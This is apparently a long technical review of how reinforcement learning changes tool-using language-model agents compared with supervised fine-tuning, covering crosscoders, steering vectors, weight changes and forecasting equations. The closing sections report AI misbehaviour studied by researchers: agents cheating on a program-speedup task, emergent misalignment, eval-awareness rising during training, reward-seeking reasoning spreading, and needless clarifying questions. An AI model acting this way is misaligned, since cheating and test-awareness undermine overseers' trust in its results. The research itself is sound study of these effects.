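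Even if the expansion is real, the agent doesn't seem to have learned new actions. An agent can solve new problems by combining old actions more reliably. The original model predicted the GRPO agent's search queries better than the agent's reasoning about the results. Reasoning is often harder to predict than a query that repeats a name from the question, so part of this difference may have existed before training. But Zhai and colleagues also conclude that GRPO mostly shifted the agent toward search strategies that the original model already used.

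Zhu and colleagues found more consistent signs of expansion. Their trained agents stayed ahead of the original model as the number of attempts grew, on four benchmarks that included tool calls and database queries. They also measured how likely the original model was to produce the trained agent's behavior on terminal tasks. It was only slightly less likely to produce the trained agent's individual actions than its own, but the differences added up over a whole attempt. This is consistent with the trained agent combining familiar actions in ways the original model rarely does, but it doesn't prove it. The measurement for whole attempts depends on the exact wording of the reasoning, and the original model might reach the same result in other words.

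Neither study classified the agents' actions as Abdulsalam and colleagues did, so neither can rule out that some commands were new combinations of old ones. Rare tool calls pose the same problem for agents as rare complete solutions did for Qu's models. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) reports that outcome rewards gave computer-use agents no signal for learning tool calls they never made successfully, a problem especially with harder tools. Its method therefore adds a bonus the first time an agent successfully makes a particular call that changes something, whether or not the attempt solves the task.

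## What changes inside the model?

Researchers can also look for the effects of training in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. In one study of tool use, the original model could be made to name some of the available tools, but only the version trained with reinforcement learning wrote calls in the required format. If the common view were right, the two versions would instead write calls in the same form and differ in their decisions.

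### One set of features for two models

Qwen2.5-3B represents each token at each layer with 2,048 numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers describe the activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to Python code and another to the description of a tool.

Analyzing two models separately would produce two lists of features with no obvious correspondence. A crosscoder learns one list for both. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, write it as

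f = ReLU(Σ_i W_enc⁽ⁱ⁾ a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b_enc)

â⁽ⁱ⁾ = W_dec⁽ⁱ⁾ f + b_dec⁽ⁱ⁾

The first line, the encoder, turns the activations a⁽ⁱ⁾ of both models into one list of feature strengths, f. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line, the decoder, uses f to reconstruct each model's activations. The crosscoder learns to reconstruct them accurately with as few active features as possible.

Each feature has a separate set of decoder weights for each model, and their size shows how much the feature matters in that model. If the total size is d_O for the original model and d_T for the trained one, the ratio d_T/(d_O + d_T) is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally, close to 1 for a feature found only in the trained model, and close to 0 for one that training removed.

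### Tool names carry over, but the format doesn't

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with Qian and colleagues' *ToolRL* version of it. They trained 48 crosscoders with different settings. For each one, they replaced a model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, let the model continue from there, and scored its answers to 100 prompts.

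Before this replacement, the original model never named a suitable tool. Afterwards, it named one in 6.8% of its answers, averaged over the 48 crosscoders. It never produced the required format, an opening tag and a JSON field for the tool's name. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the two models partly share the features for choosing a tool, but that the features for writing the call template are specific to the trained model. They describe the most distinctive of these as template detectors.

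This reverses the usual roles of SFT and reinforcement learning, and the training setup may explain why. *ToolRL* used no SFT on tool calls beforehand, and its reward scored the format directly, so reinforcement learning had to teach whatever format the model lacked. The result fits the conditional reading, but it doesn't show what a pure outcome reward would do after SFT.

Qian and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, but Shportko and colleagues used plain Qwen2.5-3B as the original model in their comparison. Some of the features that Shportko and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning could therefore come from instruction tuning. This matters for syntax in particular, because the smaller instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model in Hao and colleagues' experiments already wrote valid calls before reinforcement learning.

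The 6.8% is weak evidence that the original model could choose tools. An answer counted as correct if the tool it named roughly matched any tool listed in the prompt, so the model could score by copying a name from the list. The crosscoder had also learned from 40,000 of *ToolRL*'s instructions and outputs, and from the trained model's activations, so it could have supplied information that the original model didn't have. Shportko and colleagues give a similar explanation.

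The zero result for format is more consistent, since it held for all 48 crosscoders. But a model that used the correct format 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never using it in 100 prompts. The models also used greedy decoding, which could hide even a large rise in the probability of the opening tag.

### How much did the crosscoder's design determine?

In 36 of the 48 crosscoders, the researchers reserved some features for each model. A feature reserved for the trained model can't contribute to the original model's reconstruction, so the design partly accounts for the finding that some features belong to only one model. In one of these crosscoders, the reserved features formed a clearly separate group, but in a matching crosscoder without reserved features, the features most specific to the trained model were mixed in with the rest.

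The reserved features can't explain the zero for format, because the original model also scored zero with the 12 crosscoders that had none.

The evidence that the distinctive features detect the template is mixed. Shportko and colleagues ranked features by how much more active they were on tool-use text than on general web text. This ranking favors features that respond to anything typical of a tool prompt. A language model then described the top ten features in one crosscoder. It described the first as being about instructions to use tools and the second as being about retrieving information with identifiers. The feature it described as being about the structure and syntax of a tool call ranked seventh.

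They also tested whether a single feature could change behavior. Multiplying the contribution of one reserved feature by 32 raised the trained model's rate of correct tool names by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 48 to 82. They selected the best result from many combinations of features and strengths and didn't repeat it on new prompts. Without reserved features, one feature raised the rate by 47.5 points, and the best result was a 70-point increase using 33 features.

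This feature may control whether the model makes a call more than how it writes the call. In the paper's example, the prompt lists seven tools but apparently contains no request from a user. The trained model normally outputs a question about what the user wants. When the feature is amplified, it instead outputs a made-up request to split a list of numbers, followed by a valid call to split them. Across the 48 crosscoders, the trained model's scores for format and tool name never differed by more than two points. When it made a call, both were nearly always correct.

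### A direction for the decision to call

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* using pairs of coding prompts that differed by one verb. Qwen3-8B opened a tool call when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" it.

They recorded the activations at layer 24, at the last position of the prompt, and averaged the difference between the two kinds of prompt over 300 pairs. They call the resulting direction in activation space the tool-call vector. On 200 new pairs, adding it made the model open a call for every "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it prevented every call for the "write" prompts.

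After the researchers adjusted its size, the same direction also worked for web searches, database queries and emails. It was less reliable in long customer-service conversations with at least 16 tools. There, subtracting it prevented 36.7% of the calls, and adding it produced calls in 70% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of the decisions. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in six other models.

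So a model's tendency to call a tool can change a lot while its weights and the format instructions stay the same. This is some evidence that the decision to call a tool is separate from the form of the call. But Gong and colleagues measured the decision by whether the first token was the opening tag, which belongs to both syntax and strategy, as in the log example. They didn't test whether the rest of the call was valid. By their measure, Hao and colleagues' collapsed model, which opened a call and immediately ended its turn, would have counted as calling a tool every time.

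The prompt's description of the format also strongly affected the decision. The table shows the average probability that Qwen3-8B opened a call.

| Instructions in the prompt | Neutral request | Request to discuss or analyze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role, tool descriptions and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Without the format template | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| Without the tool descriptions | 0.95 | 0.41 |
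| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

With only the template, the model nearly always opened a tool call, even though the prompt described no tools. Without the template, it almost never used the tag. It might have tried to call a tool in some other form, but the measurement can't distinguish that from answering directly.

Gong and colleagues found that features in layers 21 to 23 reduced the model's tendency to call a tool when the prompt asked for discussion. At layer 34, a feature that responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions helped produce the opening tag. Setting this feature alone to its value from the matching "write" prompt made the model open a call in 37% of the "discuss" cases. The decision to call may therefore form in earlier layers than the token that expresses it, though both experiments measured effects on the same token.

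The study didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which stage of training produced the vector. Researchers could compute the vector in a supervised checkpoint, add it to the agent trained from that checkpoint, and count how many of the resulting calls parse. If the agent made more calls and the share that parsed stayed the same, the decision to call a tool would be separable from the syntax of the call, which matters for the common view that reinforcement learning changes only strategy.

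### SFT adds more distinctive features

Shi and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same mathematics data, without tools. Every trained model shared most of its features with the original. SFT added many features that were almost unique to the trained model and removed others, whereas reinforcement learning added and removed few. A crosscoder covering all three models at once showed the same pattern.

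The timing of the changes also differed between SFT and reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues listed the 50 most distinctive features at several points in training. Many features stayed on the list throughout SFT, but during reinforcement learning the list changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until late in training.

That turnover may partly reflect the method. The researchers trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they note elsewhere that feature numbers needn't correspond across separately trained crosscoders. The high overlap for SFT suggests that the numbers did correspond to some extent here. But if reinforcement learning makes hardly any features distinctive, small errors in the crosscoders could reorder the top 50.

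Even a few new features can have large effects. Shi and colleagues looked at questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. On these questions, 50 features in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the larger one were consistently more active after reinforcement learning. Switching these features off made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Turning them up in the original models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the answers.

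The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the original models had answered all of these questions wrong. On a question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a disturbance that only scrambled the answers would have corrected some of them. The highest figures are well above 25%, but the lowest is below it.

### Is the change larger than the noise between runs?

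A difference between an original and a trained model could also be due to chance in that training run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* by repeatedly training Qwen3-1.7B on function calling, with SFT in some runs and GRPO in others. They ran 500 passages of general text through each version of the model, recorded which features at layer 14 tended to be active together with which features at layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest links.

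The distance between two models is the share of links, among all those in either set, that only one model has.

| Training | Distance between repeated runs | Distance from the original | Runs clearly beyond the noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Every SFT run was further from the original model than any two SFT runs were from each other. The GRPO runs were no further from the original model than from one another, even though GRPO improved function-calling accuracy. Chen and colleagues repeated the SFT result with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

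The paper calls the GRPO result a non-detection, which does not mean that GRPO changed nothing. The GRPO distance of 0.036 is more than half the distance for SFT. The GRPO runs also seem to have changed many of the same links. If two runs had changed entirely different links, their distance from each other would be about twice their distance from the original. The two distances are about equal, so roughly half of the links that changed in one run must also have changed in the other. The same calculation gives about 70% for SFT. Some of this overlap may come from links near the cut-off of 10,000, which any small change could push in or out.

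The test also provides little evidence about syntax in particular, because it used general text rather than tool calls. When Chen and colleagues tried it on function-calling prompts, it was too noisy to detect even the effect of SFT. They trained with GRPO for only 100 to 300 steps. The five runs varied in length, and one used a different reward.

Their objection does apply to studies like the two crosscoder comparisons. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how many of the features that distinguish the *ToolRL* model would reappear if Qian and colleagues trained it again.

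### Few weights seem to change

Comparisons of the weights also suggest that reinforcement learning makes smaller changes than SFT. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights in a range of published models stayed the same after reinforcement learning, counting changes of up to 0.00001 as none. After SFT, only 6% to 15% did. In two experiments, they trained a model again, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got a model almost identical to the first.

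These weights are spread throughout the network. Nearly all the weight matrices changed to a similar extent, and the changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they could affect a matrix's output in almost every independent direction.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured changes relative to the size of each weight, which suits the 16-bit format developers usually use to store weights. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Even if 92% of weights are unchanged, about 2.4 billion change in a 30-billion-parameter model.

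Many of the "unchanged" weights may have changed too little to register, because the 16-bit format rounds away any change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's value. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They argue that the location of the changes is the more basic pattern. A weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input much more than others. Reinforcement learning tends to bypass the weights that matter most for these principal directions, while SFT concentrates its changes on them. They found the same pattern in six agents, including ones trained for web research, software engineering and online shopping.

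The learning rate makes other comparisons hard to interpret as well. Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the same mathematics problems with GRPO and with SFT. The weights changed roughly 40 to 50 times as much with SFT, but SFT also used a learning rate 50 times as high. Each method worked best at its own rate, so the difference in weight change is real in practice, but it may have little to do with whether training rewards outcomes or imitates examples.

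### Why a small change in weights can change behavior a lot

A model adds up thousands of products of weights and activations to compute each token's score. Suppose 4,000 weights each change by 0.001, and each multiplies an activation of size 1. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.06. If they all move the score in the same direction, it changes by 4. For a closing tag with a probability of 0.999 and a single alternative, lowering the tag's score by 4 reduces its probability to about 0.95. About one call in nineteen would lack its tag, although no weight had changed by more than 0.001. Training produces changes that work together because the gradient adjusts each weight in the direction that helps the objective.

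In Rajani and colleagues' results, GRPO changed the weights only slightly but reduced the share of prompts on which the model followed every checkable instruction from 68% to 47%. In the same run, the model quickly learned to use the tags that the format reward required. A small update was evidently enough to change the form of its output.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers that adjust a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters. The adjusted model scored 91% on the GSM8K math problems. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) similarly matched fully trained models on mathematics by training only vectors that are added to the activations, much like the tool-call vector.

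Some small updates work poorly. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), a method that trains only scaling factors reached 22.3% accuracy, while the smallest version of LoRA reached 40.5%. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) traces most of the gain in reasoning to a single direction in each matrix's update. But that direction has to be scaled up to work on its own, and it doesn't account for most of the update's size.

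A large change in weights can also leave behavior as it was. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues rotated the weights of some layers, which changed the numbers but not the model's outputs. Chen and colleagues' SFT runs trained only added weights amounting to 0.37% of the model, but they changed the links between features more than GRPO did, which could update every weight.

The location of the changes doesn't show whether they affect syntax either. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), reinforcement learning rarely changes the output head, the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for tokens, while SFT changes it considerably. But changes in earlier layers can alter that state, and therefore which token the model chooses, even if the output head stays the same. Rajani and colleagues found the largest changes in the middle layers, in the matrices that determine which earlier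 tokens the model attends to. They suggest that training redirects the model's attention to different parts of a problem. That could help an agent detect an unexpected tool result, but a model also has to attend to earlier tokens to close the right bracket.

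## How well can the trained agent's behaviour be predicted from the supervised checkpoint?

Reinforcement learning can change the form of an agent's tool calls as well as its strategy, as structural collapse shows, so a developer can't assume that the trained agent will write its calls the way the supervised checkpoint does. A developer can often forecast the direction of a change in strategy by checking whether the checkpoint's rollouts with a certain behaviour earn more reward than those without it. It's much harder to forecast how far the behaviour will move.

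### One recipe, three outcomes

*PRIOR* tests this with tools. It fine-tunes three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, to answer questions with two tools, one that enlarges part of an image and one that runs Python code. Each copy was trained on 2,000 example trajectories, 500 of which used no tools and were the same for all three copies. The other 1,500 each contained one tool call for the first copy, two or three for the second, and at least four for the third. All three copies then went through the same 32 updates of GRPO, with a reward only for the correct final answer.

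The table shows the results on 6,431 questions about charts, diagrams and other images, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Calls per SFT example | Accuracy with tools available | Accuracy without tools | Tool initiation rate | Calls per rollout that uses tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59.3% → 67.7% | 59.7% → 67.7% | 67.7% → 75.0% | 1.2 → 1.3 |
| 2–3 | 47.4% → 67.7% | 62.1% → 70.6% | 58.5% → 20.8% | 4.0 → 3.0 |
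| 4 or more | 43.5% → 66.2% | 63.5% → 68.9% | 50.6% → 5.4% | 5.6 → 6.3 |

With tools available, the three models ended within 1.5 points of each other in accuracy. But their tool initiation rates, which ranged from 51% to 68% at the supervised checkpoints, ranged from 5% to 75% after reinforcement learning. A developer who knew only the checkpoint rates could have guessed their final order, but not that one would rise while another fell almost to zero.

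Some of the strategy carried over from the supervised checkpoint. When a model used a tool at all, the number of calls stayed fairly close to the checkpoint's, and the order of the three models didn't change.

The accuracy columns predict tool initiation better. Making tools available lowered accuracy by 0.3 points for the one-call checkpoint, 14.7 for the next and 20.1 for the last. The more tools lowered a checkpoint's accuracy, the more reinforcement learning reduced their use. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but there is a mathematical reason to expect this pattern.

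Some of the decline may reflect malformed calls rather than a change in strategy. The paper counts a rollout as using tools only if the software tried to execute at least one call, so a rollout in which every call was malformed counts as tool-free. The paper doesn't report how many such rollouts there were.

### An equation for tool use

*PRIOR* derives the following equation for a single question:

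dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

I is the tool initiation rate, C is the accuracy of rollouts that use tools, and D is the accuracy of those that don't. Time, t, measures training in units over which the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). The right-hand side is the covariance between using a tool and succeeding. For any other feature of a rollout, the covariance between that feature and success likewise determines how strongly GRPO pushes on it.

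Suppose half the rollouts use a tool, and 40% of those succeed, compared with 60% of the others. Then

dI/dt = 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.05

so the tool initiation rate initially falls by 5 percentage points per unit of time. Meanwhile, C is rising at a rate of C(1 − C), or 24 points per unit. The agent gets better at using the tool while using it less.

The equation also gives the final initiation rate. At the start, 20% of all rollouts succeed with a tool and 30% succeed without one. Training removes the failures and keeps the two kinds of success in the same proportion, so the initiation rate settles at 0.2/0.5, or 40%.

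That is a much smaller decline than in the experiment. We can apply the equation to the model trained on four or more calls, treating all the questions as one. Even if the model's tool-using rollouts had never succeeded, the equation predicts an initiation rate of about 30% by the time accuracy reached 66%. The measured rate was 5.4%. Differences between questions could explain part of the gap, because a question that the model always or never gets right contributes nothing to the rise in accuracy.

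Another likely reason is that the derivation treats each possible rollout as having its own probability, which training can adjust without affecting the others. In a real model, all rollouts depend on the same weights, so a model that learns to avoid tools on one question may avoid them on others too. The derivation also assumes a finite set of rollouts, all possible from the start, and smooth training without sampling noise, and it uses a simplified update rather than GRPO itself. The equation is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

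### Does reasoning before a call protect tool use?

The researchers suspected that the examples with many calls included too little reasoning before each one. Examples with a single call averaged 623 tokens of reasoning before it, compared with 302 before each call in examples with two or three calls and 161 in those with four or more. They hypothesized that a model that learns to reason before a call also learns when a call is useful, so its tool use is more likely to survive reinforcement learning. But the three sets of examples had similar total lengths, so more calls left less room for reasoning before each one, and the first comparison can't separate the effect of the number of calls from that of the amount of reasoning before each.

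To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained new models on examples from the set that had four or more tool calls, then applied the same reinforcement learning. They adjusted the number of passes through the data so that the main versions saw similar amounts of text.

| Examples used for SFT | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- |
| All 2,000 | 66.2% |
| 320 with the longest average reasoning before a call | 69.8% |
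| 320 chosen at random | 66.7% |
| Random choice, matched for source, tool, number of calls and length | 68.4% |
| Those with the longest total reasoning | 65.2% |
| 720 with the longest average reasoning before a call | 67.9% |
| The same 720, with about half of that reasoning deleted | 65.9% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the reasoning itself matters, since the questions, calls and answers are the same in both. The benefit of selecting examples for their reasoning is less certain. Over three training runs, training on the 320 selected examples gave an average of 69.6%, compared with 67.5% for the full set, which had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The selected examples gave a score only 1.4 points higher than the matched random choice, apparently from a single run of each.

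The filter didn't preserve tool use, at least at first. After 32 updates, the initiation rate had fallen from 57% to about 6% with the filtered examples and from 62% to 8% with the full set. *PRIOR* argues that the model trained on the filtered examples instead uses its tools better. With tools available, its accuracy rose by 1.2 points, while the accuracy of the model trained on the full set fell by 2.7.

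The results on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, don't fully fit that explanation. With tools available, the filtered model gained 1.0 point but called a tool on only 0.6% of the questions, so the calls could have added at most 0.6 points. The remaining 0.4 points or more must come from noise, from malformed calls that the paper counts as no call, or from how the model answers directly when the prompt lists tools. The other model lost 2.1 points and called a tool on 2.2% of the questions, so its calls could explain the whole loss only if nearly all of them turned a right answer into a wrong one.

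A longer run shows that extrapolating from the start of training is risky. The filtered model's initiation rate dropped from 58.5% to 2.9% after 16 updates, then recovered to 19.1% after 64. With the full set, it went from 59.8% to 0.1%. On a single question, the rate predicted by the equation never reverses direction, because whichever option is more accurate at the start stays more accurate. The average over many questions can reverse if tool use disappears quickly on some and grows slowly on others.

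The content of the calls was no easier to predict. GPT-6.1-Sol, acting as a judge, rated the tool and arguments appropriate more often for the filtered model, both before and after reinforcement learning. But for the model trained on the full set, reinforcement learning lowered the share of appropriate calls from 33% to 22% on one benchmark and raised it from 38% to 57% on another. The samples were small, apparently about 32 trajectories each, so only the larger changes are informative.

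### Forecasting a behavior from its advantage

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more general forecasting method. Reflection is an AI company, and Beam is its open-weight model, with 501 billion parameters. The company wanted to know which behaviours of the supervised checkpoint, such as unnecessary formatting, would increase during reinforcement learning.

The method requires two measurements from a few dozen groups of scored rollouts at the checkpoint. The first is π, the share of rollouts that show the behavior (π stood for a policy in earlier formulas). The second is the behavior's selective advantage, g, which is the average reward of rollouts with the behavior minus that of rollouts without it, measured in standard deviations of reward within a group. If answers with needless headings score half a standard deviation lower than answers without them, g is −0.5.

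The forecast starts from how much weight a behavior gains in one batch:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here θ is the behaviour's score, like a logit, and Ā is the mean advantage of the rollouts that show the behaviour. The constant κη describes how fast the model learns under a particular training recipe. Reflection fits κη on one completed run and reuses it for other runs.

Advantages average to zero within a group, so rollouts with the behavior have a mean advantage of g(1 − π) and the others −gπ. Multiplying each by its share of the rollouts gives a gain of κη · gπ(1 − π) for the behavior and an equal loss for the alternative. The log-odds of the behavior, L = log(π/(1 − π)), therefore change at twice that rate:

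dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

The behavior spreads if g is positive, declines if g is negative, and keeps its original share if g is close to zero. This matches the earlier argument about syntax, since 1 − π is zero for valid JSON that appears in every rollout, and g is zero for a harmless formatting quirk.

A similar equation forecasts the reward, R:

dR/dt = κη · σ_R

where σ_R is the standard deviation of reward within groups. Reward rises fastest while rollouts for the same task still differ in quality. Across 318 training runs, the forecast gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A forecast based only on pass@k, which indicates how much room there is to improve, had a correlation of 0.46.

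Those correlations are for gains in reward, not for single behaviours. Reflection also reports that the method correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, but doesn't report how often the method was wrong. The company used the forecasts to change its rewards and filters, for example to reduce heavy use of templates.

### Rare and unrewarded behaviors are the hardest cases

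The equations in the two papers look alike, but *PRIOR*'s gives the rate of change of a behaviour's probability, while *Reflection*'s gives the rate of change of its log-odds. The difference matters most for rare behaviours. Suppose three behaviours have the same constant advantage and start out in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of rollouts. By *Reflection*'s equation, the 1% behaviour takes about 8 times as long as the 10% behaviour to reach half of all rollouts, and the 0.1% behaviour takes about 76 times as long. *PRIOR*'s equation implies that the log-odds change at a constant rate, so the two rarer behaviours take only about 2 and 3 times as long. Neither paper tests its equation on behaviours this rare, so a developer can't safely assume that a rare unwanted behaviour will stay rare.

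Unrewarded behaviors may also change during training. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* analyzes a simple learner that chooses among three options, two of which earn the same high reward. Whichever of the two starts out more common increases its lead, because the learner samples it more often and so reinforces it more. If the two start out equally common and each update uses only a few samples, chance determines which one becomes more common, so the result varies between runs.

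This toy model gives each complete way of doing a task its own score. A language model writes a space after a colon as part of a longer output, so if the space doesn't affect success, training doesn't consistently make it more or less likely. Habits that persist through a whole rollout, such as a style of reasoning, may fit the toy model better. Geodesic, a research group, notes that the exact dynamics depend on the assumption of separate scores and that the toy model doesn't prove language models behave this way.

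### A habit that spread from tool tasks to conversation

A forecast of the agent's behaviour on one kind of task can miss how training changes its behaviour on another. Reflection trained a version of Beam on tasks in which the agent uses tools to help a simulated user, for instance in customer service. In some tasks, the user initially left out necessary information and the agent had to ask for it. After this training, the model also asked unnecessary follow-up questions in ordinary conversations.

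Asking a question was the right strategy in the tool tasks, where it had a positive g. A developer who measured g only on those tasks would have correctly predicted that the agent would ask more questions, but not where else it would ask them. The same weights produce both kinds of conversation, so a habit can spread to tasks where it brings no reward.

Reflection corrected this by adding two graders to the reward for helpful conversation. One penalized unnecessary content, including needless follow-up questions, and the other penalized withholding content, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering. The company weighted each penalty by how well the grader's judgments matched human labels. It reports that the unnecessary questions became less common but gives no figures, and it doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of SFT, which included similar conversations.

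More serious traits can also spread beyond the training task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, can then give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This happened with several kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

### The best checkpoint may not produce the best agent

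Developers often choose the supervised checkpoint with the highest benchmark score and apply reinforcement learning to it. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice by training hundreds of models on mathematics. In one set of Llama 3 models, the score after supervised fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

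The score after SFT was a misleading guide to the score after reinforcement learning in two common cases. Training on the same examples for eight passes instead of two gave a better score after SFT but a worse one after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest examples raised the SFT score quickly but left less to gain from reinforcement learning. With Qwen3 models, SFT on more examples raised the SFT score substantially without improving the final one.

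Kang and colleagues then looked for better predictors, including pass@64 and the model's loss on examples held out from SFT. This loss rises when a model memorizes its training data. The table shows how well each measure ranked the checkpoints by final accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| What varied during SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Held-out loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3, 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
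| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo, 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3, 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | – |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo, 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | – |

Held-out loss doesn't work for comparing models trained on different selections of examples, because some selections will be more like the held-out set than others.

Pass@64 can predict the trained agent's performance better than pass@1 does. Suppose one checkpoint solves an easy problem 99% of the time and a hard one 0.1% of the time, while another solves each 30% of the time. The first has the higher average pass@1, about 50% against 30%. If training multiplies the odds of success on each problem by ten, the first checkpoint's average stays at about 50% and the second's rises to 81%. The second checkpoint already has the higher pass@64 before training, almost 100% against 53%.

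Pass@k was the weaker predictor in Reflection's experiments, but Reflection was predicting how much the reward would rise in a given run, while Kang and colleagues were predicting the best accuracy a model reached over several long runs. Pass@k indicates how far a model can improve but not how quickly. Reflection also found that two checkpoints with the same score can learn at different speeds. When it rewrote the reasoning in its SFT conversations to be more concise, the starting score didn't change, but the score rose much faster during reinforcement learning.

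Kang and colleagues left agents to future work. Pass@64 takes far more compute to measure for an agent than in mathematics, because it requires 64 complete attempts at every task, including all the tool calls. It also measures only success. The three models in *PRIOR* ended with nearly the same accuracy, so even a perfect forecast of accuracy wouldn't have revealed that one of them had almost stopped using its tools.

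### Does reinforcement learning select dispositions or create them?

A supervised checkpoint can be used to predict an agent's behaviour only if that behaviour is already present in the checkpoint, and researchers disagree about how often it is. Besides the dispute over pass@k, which concerns what a model can do, there is a similar one about what it tends to do, such as whether it cheats when it gets the chance.

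One view is that reinforcement learning mostly selects among behaviors the model already has. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) describe reinforcement learning for mathematics and coding as amplifying behaviors learned in pretraining.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* offers some evidence from large commercial models. The team applied only SFT to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through the other training stages. The results were very similar on a range of safety tests. In one test, the researchers measured how often the model cheated when it worked as an agent in a container and had to speed up a program.

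The team cautions that this may not hold for other models or for later versions of Gemini. One reader replied that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, in which case we could learn little from the result about what stronger training can do. Averages can also stay similar when changes on different tasks cancel out.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that tool-using agents kept the effects of safety training after later training for helpfulness. This shows that a disposition can survive a later stage of training. But Plaut used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, so the agents weren't learning from the outcomes of their own rollouts.

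Reflection agrees that the supervised checkpoint is informative about alignment, but found that behaviors can become much more or less common during reinforcement learning. Its model Beam rarely admitted that it didn't know the answer to a factual question. Because reinforcement learning can't reward a behavior that never occurs, the company first added examples of such admissions to the supervised fine-tuning data.

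Changes in how often a model mentions that it is being tested also fit the middle position. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) tracked this behaviour through each stage of an open model's training. It increased substantially during SFT, collapsed during DPO, and increased again during reinforcement learning. The behaviour had already appeared before reinforcement learning, but a measurement taken just before that stage would have badly underestimated how often it occurred afterwards.

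Others argue that reinforcement learning can produce dispositions unlike any the model had before. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* starts from the idea that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and that SFT makes some of them more prominent. Weak reinforcement learning might do the same. But under strong reinforcement learning, a model's written reasoning can become hard for people to read, which wouldn't happen if training only chose between human-like characters. This suggests that new dispositions can form, but an outcome reward doesn't score the reasoning, so its wording may drift without any change in the model's dispositions.

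The macros that a model learned in the symbol-rewriting task are stronger evidence of something new, but they are skills rather than dispositions. None of the studies here shows a comparable new disposition in a tool-using agent.

The two views can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a behavior may be too rare for a test to find but common enough for training to reinforce. Suppose a behavior appears once in a million rollouts. A test of 10,000 rollouts has about a 1% chance of finding it. Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts while training Beam, so such a behavior would have come up about a hundred times if its frequency had stayed constant, and it would have looked new to the developer.

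Whether those few occurrences matter depends on how strongly and how widely the training rewards them. *Physics of RL* studies this with a toy model in which the rare behaviour is reasoning about how to get reward. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training tasks have to be for it to become dominant, but with enough variety it still does. Variety helps because every task reinforces a strategy that works on all of them, while only one task reinforces a habit specific to it.

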